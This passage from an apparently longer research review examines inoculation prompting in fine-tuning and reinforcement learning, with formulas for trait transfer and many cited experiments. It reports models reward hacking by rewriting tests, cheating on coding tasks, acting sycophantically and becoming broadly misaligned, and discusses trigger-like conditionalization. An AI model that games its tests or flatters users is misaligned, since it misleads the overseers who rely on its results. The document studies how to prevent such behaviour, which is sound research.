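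This account doesn't explain why only the Reddit model got worse, but the form of the prompts may be relevant. The coding prompt also described the problem to solve, and the response still followed that description. One of the researchers argued in the same discussion that the model was therefore learning to ignore only part of its instructions. The Reddit prompt contained only the inoculation request and the post, so a polite reply to "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" contradicted most of the only instruction. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

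The two teams also disagree about partly clean data. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 secure and 6,000 insecure code samples, where a special trigger marked the insecure ones. A prompt that only described a malicious assistant gave much less protection than one that linked the malice to an unusual token. They infer that an inoculation prompt must fit the whole dataset. But with the equal mix of cheating and correct Python solutions, the request to cheat worked even though it was wrong for half the examples. The experiments used different traits and measures, and members of both teams left the conflict for further work to resolve.

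### Reinforcement learning

Both October papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed and the prompt affects only what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or judge rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An inoculation prompt used while the model writes therefore also changes which responses the model can learn from.

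A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it, is

advantage_i = (reward_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Prompting for the undesired trait during training can leave a model with little practice at the desired one. Suppose a model attempts an honest solution 30% of the time under an ordinary prompt, but only 2% of the time when the prompt asks it to cheat. The chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one honest attempt is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, under the ordinary prompt and 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, under the cheating prompt. If all eight responses cheat successfully, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If seven cheat successfully and one honest attempt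 fails, the honest attempt scores below the mean of 0.875, and training makes honest attempts even rarer.

Models that learn to cheat can lose an ability even when training uses no inoculation prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the code that tests the answer. The model returned both files and earned its reward if the test passed, so it could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on demonstrations, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned to cheat in 96% of its final responses, and some models stopped producing correct solutions that they could produce before.

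Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried inoculation prompting on this puzzle with Qwen3-8B. They measured the desired ability on a version without the test code, where cheating was impossible. The best inoculation prompt they found reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model trained with it solved fewer puzzles than one trained with their own method, GRAFT. GRAFT directs what the model learns from detected cheating into an adapter that the developer later removes. It raised the solve rate by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. GRAFT's training also included some extra coding problems, but leaving them out made no significant difference.

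Inoculation did as well as GRAFT in another version of the puzzle, where only half of the training prompts allowed cheating. This fits the account of exploration above. When cheating is impossible, the model can earn a reward only by solving the puzzle, so it keeps practising the desired ability regardless of the instructions in the prompt. Other differences between the two versions could also have contributed.

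A developer can avoid the effect on exploration by using different prompts for sampling and updating. In recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues, the model writes its responses under the ordinary prompt, and the inoculation prompt appears only when training updates the weights. In the illustration above, the model would start out making honest attempts 30% of the time instead of 2%.

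Using one prompt to generate responses and another for the update can also help when the first prompt asks for something desirable. One participant in the discussion of the October papers suggested telling models during training to report their own cheating, then realised that this could inoculate them against reporting it later. The proposed remedy was to include the request when the model writes its responses but leave it out of the update, so that the model would still have to learn to report.

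The desired trait competes less with the undesired one when a response can earn a reward for both. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined requests for advice with strict formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. They rewarded a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model equally for dangerous advice and for following the format. They trained some models with prompts, drawn from a pool of eight, that described a misaligned assistant. These models' ability to follow instructions rose steadily and was nearly the same with and without an inoculation prompt at test time.

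The reward formula suggests why this set-up is favourable. If every response in a group is equally dangerous, subtracting the group mean cancels the reward for danger, so the model learns only from differences in formatting. The test requests also stated the formatting rules, so this experiment, like the coding and arithmetic tasks, measured an ability the prompt asked for.

Neither reinforcement learning experiment with inoculation had a desired-only reference. This would have been a model rewarded only for following the format in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, and only for genuine solutions in Ward and colleagues'. Ward and colleagues did include such a reference in a separate supervised experiment, where Qwen3-32B learned from long coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. To train the reference model, they removed every session judged to contain cheating. But with one training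 run per method and 99 test tasks, the experiment could easily miss a modest loss of coding ability.

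## How the wording of the prompt determines what is lost

Inoculation can weaken a desired trait in two ways. The prompt may bring out some of that trait along with the undesired one, leaving less for training to teach. Or the model may learn the trait during training but show it only weakly under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues separate these causes with a short piece of mathematics. They present it as a rough guide that will not predict every case, but it leads to a check developers can make before training.

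### The formula

For a fixed set of tasks, let T(M, C) be the extent to which model M shows trait T in context C. For example, T(M, C) could be the average score for French, from 0 to 100. The context is whatever the developer adds to the task. The neutral context, C₀, is empty, and the inoculation context, Cₛ, is an instruction s, such as a request for capitals. M₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and Mₛ is the model after fine-tuning in the inoculation context.

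The derivation assumes that training continues until the model matches the data as closely as possible. Under the training prompt, the trait then reaches an optimum T*, which depends on the data but not on the prompt:

T(Mₛ, Cₛ) = T*

If nine in ten training answers are in French, for example, T* is 90.

Training also changes the trait in the neutral context, though not necessarily by the same amount. The transfer ratio k compares the two changes:

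k = [T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(Mₛ, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

If k is 1, training changes the trait as much without the instruction as with it, and if k is 0, training changes the trait only when the instruction is present. Wichers and colleagues expect k to lie between 0 and 1 in many settings, because behaviour learned in one context often carries over only partly to another.

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and replacing T(Mₛ, Cₛ) with T* gives the main result:

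T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k × [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

The left side is the change in the trait under an ordinary prompt. The bracket is the gap between the trait's level in the data and the level that the inoculation prompt elicits before training. The formula is the same for desired and undesired traits, so a prompt that elicits the desired trait also reduces how much of it the model learns.

### Two faults with the same result

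Suppose that the desired trait starts at 10 and that its optimum is 90. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | k | Elicited by the prompt before training | Result under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 10 | 10 + 1 × (90 − 10) = 90 |
| Weak transfer | 0.375 | 10 | 10 + 0.375 × (90 − 10) = 40 |
| Prompt also elicits the desired trait | 1 | 60 | 10 + 1 × (90 − 60) = 40 |

The finished model scores 40 on the desired trait in both faulty cases, but a developer can tell them apart by running the untrained model with the inoculation prompt. If the untrained model scores 60, the developer should look for a request that brings out less of the desired trait. If it scores 10, the request isn't eliciting the trait, and the loss comes from poor transfer between prompts.

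The loss of capitals in GPT-4.1 after inoculation against Spanish looks like weak transfer. The prompt "You always speak in Spanish." has little to do with writing in capitals, so it probably elicited almost no all-caps text before training.

### What full success would require

Wichers and colleagues also work out when a prompt would suppress the undesired trait completely and cost nothing in the desired one. For the undesired trait not to rise above its starting level, the prompt must satisfy

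T_bad(M₀, Cₛ) ≥ T*_bad

Before training, the model must already show as much of the undesired trait under the prompt as the data do. Training then creates no pressure to increase the trait, whatever the value of k.

For the desired trait to reach its optimum under an ordinary prompt, the condition is

T_good(M₀, Cₛ) ≤ T*_good − [T*_good − T_good(M₀, C₀)] / k

When k is 1, the right side equals the starting level, so the prompt only has to leave the desired trait unchanged. When k is below 1, the right side is lower than the starting level, so the prompt has to reduce the desired trait before training. Training then pushes the trait further, which makes up for what fails to transfer. If the starting level is 10, the optimum is 90 and k is 0.9, the prompt may elicit a level of at most 1.1. If k is below about 0.89, even a prompt that removes the trait entirely is not enough, because the score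 can't go below 0. A small loss of the desired trait is therefore normal whenever transfer is imperfect.

A low k also makes the prompt look better at suppressing the undesired trait than it is. Suppose an undesired trait starts at 5, has an optimum of 95, and reaches 50 under the inoculation prompt before training. The formula gives a final score of 50 if k is 1 but about 22 if k is 0.375. The extra suppression comes from poor transfer, which also weakens the desired trait.

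The formula can be used to screen prompts with little compute. One plain fine-tuning run gives an estimate of T* for each trait, and the developer can then test any number of candidate prompts on the untrained model. But the condition for the desired trait also contains k, and the developer has to either assume its value or measure it with a training run that uses the inoculation prompt. Screening this way also assumes that plain fine-tuning on the entangled data gives the best possible outcome, whereas normalised retention uses the desired-only reference, which can be much higher.

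### Playfulness, brevity and empathy

To test the formula, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on its own answers, written to show chosen pairs of traits. They took 3,372 instructions that people had written on the web and used half for training and half for testing. To create the training answers, they gave GPT-4.1 mini each instruction followed by a request such as "Write a playful and brief response," with the adjectives in random order. During plain training, the line added to each instruction named no trait, while during inoculated training it named only the undesired one. GPT-4.1 mini also rated the results for each trait from 0 to 100.

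When playfulness was the desired trait and brevity the undesired one, inoculation left the model almost as playful as plain training did, with almost none of the brevity. When empathy was the desired trait and playfulness the undesired one, inoculation still suppressed playfulness, but it also prevented the model from learning empathy.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each prompt elicits. Short answers aren't especially playful, but playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. The prompt "Write a playful response." therefore raised empathy before training, which left less of it for the model to learn. Across the traits, the more a prompt raised a trait before training, the less of that trait the model generally showed afterwards, as the formula implies. In one case a prompt elicited more of a trait than the data contained, and training then lowered the trait below its starting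 level.

This experiment supports the formula's main idea, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training answers in response to a very similar request, so it could show the undesired trait when asked. It also rated its own answers. If it tends to rate playful answers as empathetic, some of the lost empathy may reflect overlap between the ratings.

The same problem appears in the "explaining away" account of Bhalla and colleagues, which works with single responses instead of average trait levels. They treat training data as an implicit reward, a measure of how strongly the data favour response y to request x. An inoculation prompt changes this reward to

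remaining reward = original reward − β × [log p(y given x and the prompt) − log p(y given x)]

where p is the untrained model's probability and β is a constant. (They also include a term that depends only on x and doesn't affect what the model learns.) The bracket measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response, for any reason. If a request for playfulness also makes empathetic answers more likely, the subtraction removes part of the reward for empathy.

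Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their simple theory assumes the traits are sufficiently independent. This assumption failed when they tried to change individual formatting features, because trying to change one often changed others too. They suggest that future methods should represent which traits are part of others. For example, tables are a kind of markdown formatting, which is part of a typical assistant's style, and a developer might want to remove the tables but keep the rest.

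### Estimating k

The GPT-4.1 mini experiment also produced estimates of k. Wichers and colleagues used two sets of training answers, one playful and brief, the other empathetic and playful. They inoculated against each of the two traits in each set and measured eight traits every time, including some they had not asked for, such as optimism and scepticism. This gave 32 points (2 × 2 × 8), each comparing a trait's change under the ordinary prompt with its change under the inoculation prompt. The ratio was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

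The large changes matter most in practice, since a developer usually wants to teach a trait that the model barely shows at the start. The 32 points come from only four combinations of training data and inoculation prompt, so they are not fully independent.

The training and test prompts were also very similar. Both ended with a short request for a response, and the inoculated version had just one extra adjective. Behaviour should transfer more easily between them than between a long persona prompt and no system prompt. Wichers and colleagues say they keep inoculation prompts as simple as possible to help behaviour carry over.

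### Choosing a prompt by what it elicits

The formula predicts that the more strongly a prompt elicits the undesired trait before training, the less of that trait remains afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this in their four main settings and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between prompts that a linear relationship with elicitation accounts for, which is about 81% in the restaurant reviews but only about a third in the arithmetic and Mixtral coding tasks. The correlations are probably higher than they would be among serious candidates alone, because the calculations included some neutral and unrelated instructions, which elicit little of the trait and usually inoculate badly.

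In the arithmetic task, testing how strongly a prompt elicited the undesired behaviour before training was more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for finding good ones. Every instruction that failed to raise agreement with wrong answers before training also failed as an inoculation prompt, but three instructions that elicited a lot of agreement didn't work well either. In the Mixtral task, a worked example of cheating, used in place of an instruction, elicited no cheating before training but still inoculated well.

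A post on the Alignment Science blog of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recommends selecting prompts without fine-tuning by picking the one that most elicits the undesired behaviour. For entangled data this advice is incomplete, because the formula also requires the prompt to elicit as little of the desired trait as possible, and the correlations do not test that part separately. On two of the tasks, success was measured by the share of correct programs or the accuracy of the ratings, which mixes suppression with ability. On the other two, it was measured by the absence of agreement or harassment. A developer who wants to keep a trait should therefore score every candidate prompt on both traits.

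Riché and Warncke also found in their own experiments that the link with elicitation is a good heuristic but can't explain all the results. They call a prompt highly specific if it suppresses only the undesired trait, and say it has low specificity if it suppresses all traits about equally. Specificity depends on the model as well as the wording, so a prompt that works for one model may need testing again on another.

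### Small changes in wording

Prompts with nearly the same meaning can differ greatly in how well they inoculate. In the arithmetic task, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". With insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective.

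For the restaurant reviews, stating the misleading pattern as a fact ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews.") worked better than instructing the model to give those reviews a higher score. Adding the exact ratings made the prompt slightly worse. For the Reddit replies, asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" response reduced harassment more than asking for a "harassing" one. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work, even though that describes roughly the same kind of reply.

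An inoculation prompt may suppress the behaviour it requests but leave closely related behaviour in place. In the arithmetic task, Wichers and colleagues tried to inoculate against sycophancy (undue agreement and flattery) with prompts that asked for praise. The model later praised users less but still agreed with their wrong answers, which is the more harmful part of sycophancy. This narrowness is useful for retention because a precise request can spare other traits in the same response, but it also requires developers to identify exactly which part of the behaviour is undesirable.

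*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports a worse result on a rebuilt version of the arithmetic task. It tested 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions, with four random seeds. Prompts placed after the user's message lowered agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and the best single prompt lowered it by 55.3. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided a clear position, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. How strongly a prompt elicited sycophancy before training only weakly predicted how well it worked.

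Scoring only for agreement would have counted many of these responses as successes. The developer wanted correct answers, and suppressing agreement didn't produce them. The paper concludes that sycophancy is too broad a target and that interventions should address its components separately.

### When the prompt requests everything

The formula also covers a prompt that requests both traits in the data, such as capitalised French for the French dataset. If the model complies fully, both traits are already at their optimum, so the bracket is zero for each. Both then stay at their starting levels under ordinary prompts, whatever the value of k.

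Riché and Warncke suspect that requests for insecure code and for reward hacking, like the request for harmful medical advice, have this effect. In their experiment with insecure code, a prompt that asked for insecure code reduced emergent misalignment, but one that described general misalignment did not. The successful prompt may have worked simply because it left the model little to learn. In their coding experiment with test cases, the prompt that likewise described everything in the data stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour they wanted to keep.

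The problem is hard to avoid when the desired trait is the narrow form of the undesired one. For example, a prompt that requests insecure code necessarily requests the desired trait. When the two traits are writing in French and writing in capitals, the developer can name one without the other.

Measuring the model's loss on the training answers before fine-tuning, with the prompt added, can reveal a problem early. If that loss is already close to the level that plain fine-tuning reaches at the end, the model has little left to learn from those answers.

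### When the model can't comply

The opposite problem arises when a prompt names the undesired trait but the model doesn't produce it. Riché and colleagues built three set-ups of this kind:

- In one, the training answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on. The model could not apply this cipher on request. Inoculation failed to stop it from learning the cipher.
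- In another, the undesired trait was hate speech and the desired one was writing in capitals. The model's safety training made it refuse to produce hate speech even when the inoculation prompt asked for it, and inoculation failed to suppress the trait after training.
- The last used a base model, which follows system prompts unreliably. Inoculation did not suppress its sycophancy.

In each case, the prompt elicits no more of the undesired trait than an unrelated sentence would. So the whole gap up to T* in the formula remains, and only weak transfer can reduce what the model learns.

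This account doesn't fit the Qwen 2 base model, the exception to the link with elicitation. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse on it than inoculation prompts did. Weak transfer alone can't explain that difference, because it should affect all fixed prompts about equally. The model may have learned to follow the inoculation prompt early in training, after which the prompt could take effect. Riché and Warncke suggest a similar mechanism, in which the model quickly learns to link the undesired trait to the prompt and training then does less to teach the trait in general. If so, measuring elicitation only before training will miss some prompts that would work.

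### The assumptions behind the formula

Elicitation can also weaken during training. In preliminary experiments on the coding and Reddit tasks, Wichers and colleagues found signs that inoculation became less effective with more training steps. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in data that preserves general instruction following. The formula does not account for this effect, because it uses a single measurement from before training and assumes that training runs to completion. That assumption also fails for short runs, where the model may stop well below T*.

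The formula also assumes that the training and test tasks are alike. Many retention tests change the task, for instance from school mathematics to general conversation, which can weaken a trait even if the prompt stays the same. An estimate of k from such a test mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the prompt.

The value of k also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose training raises a trait from 60% to 99% of responses under the inoculation prompt and from 10% to 49% under the ordinary prompt. Both changes are 39 percentage points, so k is 1. Another scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of showing the trait and the probability of not showing it. On that scale the changes are about 4.2 and 2.2, so k is about 0.5. Both scales are valid, but a claim that transfer is complete holds only for the scale used.

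The strongest assumption, according to Wichers and colleagues, is that k stays roughly constant across traits and prompts. Their 32 points support this for one model and one short prompt template. When Riché and Warncke ran a similar experiment on a Qwen model, a single fixed inoculation prompt almost entirely suppressed the desired trait in each of two pairs, including French and capitals. This suggests a much smaller k.

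## How the desired trait becomes tied to the training prompt

Riché and Warncke's Qwen model lost nearly all of its French. This looks like weak transfer, because a request for capitals was unlikely to make the model answer in French before training. The model learned to answer in French mainly for prompts like those in training, and nothing in the data ruled this out.

### Two rules with the same loss

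When every training example carries the same sentence, training can't distinguish a rule of always answering in French from one that depends on the sentence, because both have the same loss. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call this underspecification. They attribute two failures to it: the desired trait weakens under ordinary prompts, and the undesired trait appears under prompts that only resemble the inoculation prompt.

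A simplified calculation shows roughly where a model might end up between the two rules. Suppose the log-odds of answering in French are a + b, where a always counts and b counts only when the training sentence is present. At the start, a is −6.9 and b is 0, so one answer in a thousand is in French. Training raises a + b to 4.6, or 99% French, a rise of 11.5. Since the sentence is present in every example, each update changes a and b equally, and each rises by 5.75. Without the sentence, the log-odds are a alone, which is now −6.9 + 5.75 = −1.15, so the model answers in French about 24% of the time.

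Now suppose the developer uses ten wordings of the request equally often, and each wording has its own b. Each example raises a and the b for its own wording, so each b rises only a tenth as much as a. As a result, a supplies about 10.5 of the 11.5 needed, and the model answers in French about 97% of the time when the prompt contains none of the ten wordings.

This argument supports rephrasing the inoculation prompt, but a real network has far more than two numbers to adjust. Rephrasings also share a meaning, and if the model responds to that meaning, ten of them will have the same effect as one. The same arithmetic applies to the undesired trait, writing in capitals, so varied wording could spread that too. The hope is that the model already writes in capitals when asked, before any training, so that training changes either number very little.

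An example without the inoculation prompt would change only a, which is the idea behind control prompts. Examples that show only the desired trait but carry the inoculation prompt don't do this. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues inoculated a dataset entirely in all-caps French, the model scored 53.3 for French under an ordinary prompt. When they replaced 5% of the data with normally capitalised French, under the same inoculation prompt, it scored 52.9.

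### Selective and indiscriminate conditionalization

Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger when the prompt contains the pattern than across a varied set of prompts without it. The pattern can be a whole system prompt, a repeated phrase or a piece of formatting. Other researchers have studied the same phenomenon under the names shortcut, backdoor and trigger.

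Inoculation aims to make capitals, but not French, depend on the prompt. Riché and Warncke think the method probably works by quickly linking the undesired trait to the prompt, which puts little pressure on the model to learn that trait as a general habit. This requires a prompt that is relevant to the undesired trait.

Indiscriminate conditionalization ties every trait in the data to the prompt, and in principle any fixed pattern can cause it. An inoculation prompt is a relevant request and also a fixed pattern, so it can have both effects at once. To tell them apart, Riché and Warncke compared three kinds of training prompt:

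- a single fixed inoculation prompt
- a single fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey or a sentence that gives the model the name and job of a perfume designer
- many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, usually several thousand, which keep the request but remove the fixed wording

They did this in seven set-ups taken from the two papers that introduced inoculation prompting.

### Trait distillation

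The first set-up used about 10,000 instructions that people had written on the web. The researchers asked a model to show two traits in each answer, then fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on the answers with the request for those traits removed. This is a form of distillation, because the model learns to do by default what it previously did on request. The researchers kept Qwen's default system prompt and put their training prompts at the start of the user's message. The neutral prompt was "Give a response to the following message:", and a typical inoculation prompt was "Give a playful response to the following message:".

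In one experiment, researchers varied the number of wordings of the inoculation prompt. One pair of traits was French (desired) and capitals (undesired), and the other was poetic (desired) and sceptical (undesired) writing. The researchers tested the models with nothing added to the user's message. With one fixed inoculation prompt, the desired trait almost disappeared in both pairs. With many rephrasings, it came back and the undesired trait stayed suppressed. This is the study's best result for rephrasing, and it is better than the researchers' explanation predicts, since removing the fixed wording should have allowed both traits to spread.

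The next comparison added irrelevant prompts and kept the neutral sentence in place during testing. The trait pairs were French and playful writing, and again poetic and sceptical writing. Some irrelevant prompts partly or completely suppressed some traits, while others had no measurable effect. In the poetic pair, a model trained with a fact about bismuth scored about the same as the models trained without any special prompt. The fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits. Using thousands of rephrasings instead restored most of the desired trait, but the undesired trait also rose slightly.

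When the researchers removed the neutral sentence from the test as well, the fixed inoculation prompt and the irrelevant prompts all suppressed both traits completely. A researcher who had tested only the inoculation prompt and measured only the undesired trait would have recorded a perfect result, missing that the desired trait was also suppressed and that irrelevant prompts had the same effect.

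### Capitalised Spanish

Riché and Warncke also repeated the experiment with school mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish. They used a system prompt to inoculate against each trait in turn, then tested on general requests with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The fixed inoculation prompt weakened both traits, whichever one it named. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 but conflicts with their result for Qwen, which kept nearly all its Spanish after inoculation against capitals.

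Rephrasing the prompt restored the desired trait again, but this time the undesired trait also returned. This is some evidence against the idea that a trait stays suppressed if the model can easily produce it on request, because the model can easily write in Spanish or in capitals when asked.

The irrelevant prompts gave the opposite result from the first set-up. Models trained with them showed both traits more strongly on general requests than models trained and tested under the same neutral prompt. Riché and Warncke call this surprising. The effect did not appear on new mathematics problems, where both traits were already close to their maximum.

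If training with any fixed sentence tied both traits to that sentence, the irrelevant prompts should have weakened the traits. The loss under the inoculation prompt must therefore have a different or additional cause here. The model may attach habits of style more readily to an instruction about style. "You always speak in Spanish." already changes how the model writes, whereas a fact about Venus doesn't, so the model may also attach the capitals more easily to the Spanish instruction. In the calculation above, b would grow faster for such an instruction. Nobody has tested this inference. It fits Tan and colleagues' finding that only prompts with a suitable meaning inoculated, but it doesn't explain why irrelevant prompts had such large effects in trait distillation.

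### The other set-ups

The table gives Riché and Warncke's ratings of the evidence. They added two variants in which the responses cited sources as an extra desired trait.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts weakened a trait | Rephrasing restored some of the desired trait | Fixed inoculation prompt weakened both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Capitalised Spanish | No, they strengthened both | Strong | Strong |
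| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice with citations | Strong | No, only the undesired trait returned | No, citations increased |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate |
| Reddit replies with citations | Moderate | No, only the undesired trait returned | No, citations increased |

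In the medical, insecure-code and reward-hacking set-ups, the narrow bad behaviour is the trait to keep and emergent misalignment is the trait to avoid. In one reward-hacking example, a user asks for a financial glossary and says more terms will earn a better grade. The response defines "Asset" and then "Financial Asset", "Liability" and then "Debt Obligation", and so on.

Rephrasing the prompt to save the desired trait removed most or all of the inoculation's protection against misalignment in all three cases. With bad medical advice, it restored most of the narrow behaviour but left only a slight reduction in misalignment. It removed most of the protection with reward hacking and all of it with insecure code.

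In these set-ups, irrelevant prompts sometimes seemed to reduce misalignment selectively, which was surprising. After training on bad medical advice, a prompt that cast the model as a chess player partly suppressed misalignment but did not affect the narrow behaviour. One irrelevant prompt also significantly reduced misalignment in the insecure-code set-up. A commenter on the post found this effect strange and reported similar results from experiments with recontextualization.

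A reply suggested that the two traits differ in how directly the data teach them. The training responses demonstrate the narrow behaviour, while misalignment arises only as a result of learning it. Such an indirect effect may be the first to weaken when the prompt changes. The choice of test questions could also contribute, because the researchers measured bad medical advice on the training questions. To separate these explanations, the same reply proposed testing three traits: one to keep, one undesired trait that the data demonstrate, and one that arises only as a consequence. Inoculating against each in turn would show whether inoculation affects demonstrated and indirect traits differently.

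The variants with citations are the clearest exception to the general pattern. The researchers suspect that misalignment or toxicity had been suppressing the citations. If so, removing the harmful trait taught alongside them can strengthen some desired traits more than conditionalization weakens them. This would also explain why rephrasing didn't help the citations, since it brought the harmful trait back. But no experiment has separated the two effects.

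Two replications were mostly inconclusive. In the Python set-up, the models showed no statistically significant misalignment, so there was nothing to suppress. Only the inoculation prompt that described everything in the data affected the desired trait.

In the Reddit set-up, the untrained model scored about 0.32 out of 1 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original experiment. The human replies in the training data scored only about 0.17 to 0.18, so learning the "desired trait" from them made this model less persuasive. The toxicity results are easier to interpret. Irrelevant prompts, inoculation prompts and rephrasings all reduced toxicity, and the fixed inoculation prompts reduced it most on average.

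### One run per point and markers that never change

Every point in Riché and Warncke's plots comes from one training run. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated their runs, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. For French under uniform inoculation, their 95% interval across three seeds was 46.1 to 60.0. Noise of that size could not make a strong trait appear absent, so the near-total losses in trait distillation are probably real. It could explain some of the effects rated moderate, and perhaps the chess player result.

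A simpler comparison gives some support for the moderate effects. The researchers trained several models under Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant," then tested them under only the second sentence. In the insecure-code and reward-hacking set-ups, this lowered emergent misalignment substantially compared with training and testing under the same prompt, even though neither prompt mentions misalignment.

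Training prompts still share some patterns when a developer varies their wording. A chat model receives each message between special marker tokens that show where the message starts and ends. If every training example has a system prompt, its markers are always present, whatever it says and even if it is empty. Riché and Warncke warn that a model trained with varied system prompts and tested with no system prompt at all will still show the trained traits less, because the markers are missing. They add that a meaning shared by the prompts can probably act as a pattern too, though a weaker one.

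### Smaller losses in six other set-ups

The near-total loss of French is atypical. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models on purely entangled data, with and without a uniform inoculation prompt, and tested them under "You are a helpful assistant." The table's last column is calculated from their scores for the undesired trait.

| Desired trait | Plain training | Uniform inoculation | Change | Suppression strength for the undesired trait |
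|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction | 99.6 | 90.2 | −9.4 | 0.36 |
| French | 27.5 | 53.3 | +25.8 | 0.95 |
| Statements of confidence | 85.2 | 71.3 | −13.9 | 0.80 |
| Historical context | 83.5 | 79.4 | −4.1 | 0.24 |
| Technical terminology | 89.5 | 87.6 | −1.9 | 0.12 |
| Conditional decision support | 84.8 | 81.5 | −3.3 | 0.18 |

Under uniform inoculation, retention relative to the desired-only reference ranges from 0.76 for conditional decision support to 1 for technical terminology, and averages about 0.88. The judge may have marked down the plain model's capitalised French, so the rise in the French score doesn't show that inoculation taught more French than plain training did. The inoculated model still scores below the desired-only reference of 67.1 for French.

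In the other five set-ups, the more the prompt suppressed the undesired trait, the further the desired trait fell, without exception. Indiscriminate conditionalization would produce this pattern, because a model that ties its behaviour closely to the training prompt will show less of both traits when the prompt is removed. But the set-ups also differ in model, traits and scoring, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

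It also means that the mild losses in the three harmful-advice set-ups are not very reassuring. The method largely preserved historical context, terminology and decision support, but it left most of the dangerous advice in place too.

### Why the estimates of k disagree

In the GPT-4.1 mini experiment, the transfer ratio k was close to 1, meaning that training changed a trait almost as much under an ordinary prompt as under the inoculation prompt. In Riché and Warncke's French experiment, k must have been close to 0 if the model still answered in French under its training prompt. No experiment has varied the possible causes of this difference one at a time, so what follows is inferred from comparing studies.

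Similar wording in the training and test prompts doesn't explain the studies' different results. The two prompts differed by one adjective in both the GPT-4.1 mini experiment and Riché and Warncke's test with the neutral sentence, where "Give a playful response" became "Give a response". Yet Riché and Warncke's fixed inoculation prompt still suppressed both traits. Similarity does matter within their study, since removing the sentence altogether made the suppression complete.

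Similar wording may be a poor guide to whether a test prompt will elicit a trait learned under the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which test prompts bring back a trait that inoculation has suppressed. They compared the model's internal state just before it answers with its average state on the inoculated training examples. For the trait of writing in capitals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the similarity of these states had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the trait's return, compared with −0.24 for the similarity of the prompts' text. The results are correlational and cover only the suppressed trait. If the desired trait behaves the same way, two prompts that look alike to a developer could still produce very different internal states in one model and similar states in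 another.

The amount of training data also differed, with about 1,700 examples for GPT-4.1 mini and about 10,000 for the Qwen model. In trait distillation, irrelevant prompts caused more suppression as the dataset grew, which is consistent with a lower k for the larger dataset. In the capitalised Spanish set-up, however, Riché and Warncke found no clear trend with size. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used 5,000 examples and got intermediate losses, but too much else differed to attribute this result to dataset size.

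The choice of model may also matter, but the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models separate the two traits better. GPT-4.1 mini did well, but the larger GPT-4.1 lost some of its capitals after inoculation against Spanish, while Tan and colleagues' small Qwen model kept its Spanish after inoculation against capitals.

The traits themselves are probably part of the answer. Most of the traits in the GPT-4.1 mini experiment were matters of degree, such as optimism or playfulness, and the ratio was somewhat lower for large changes. French starts near zero, and an answer is usually either in French or not. Take the earlier example, in which training raises the log-odds of French by 11.5 under the training prompt, and vary the share of that rise that carries over to an ordinary prompt:

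| Share of the rise in log-odds that carries over | Answers in French under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 91% |

A moderate difference in transfer can therefore separate a model that has lost nearly all of its French from one that has kept nearly all of it. This may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, whose underlying differences may be much smaller than the gaps in their scores. For the same reason, a developer who measures k on a gradual trait such as playfulness shouldn't expect the same value for a trait that is either on or off.

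### How much of the effect is genuine inoculation

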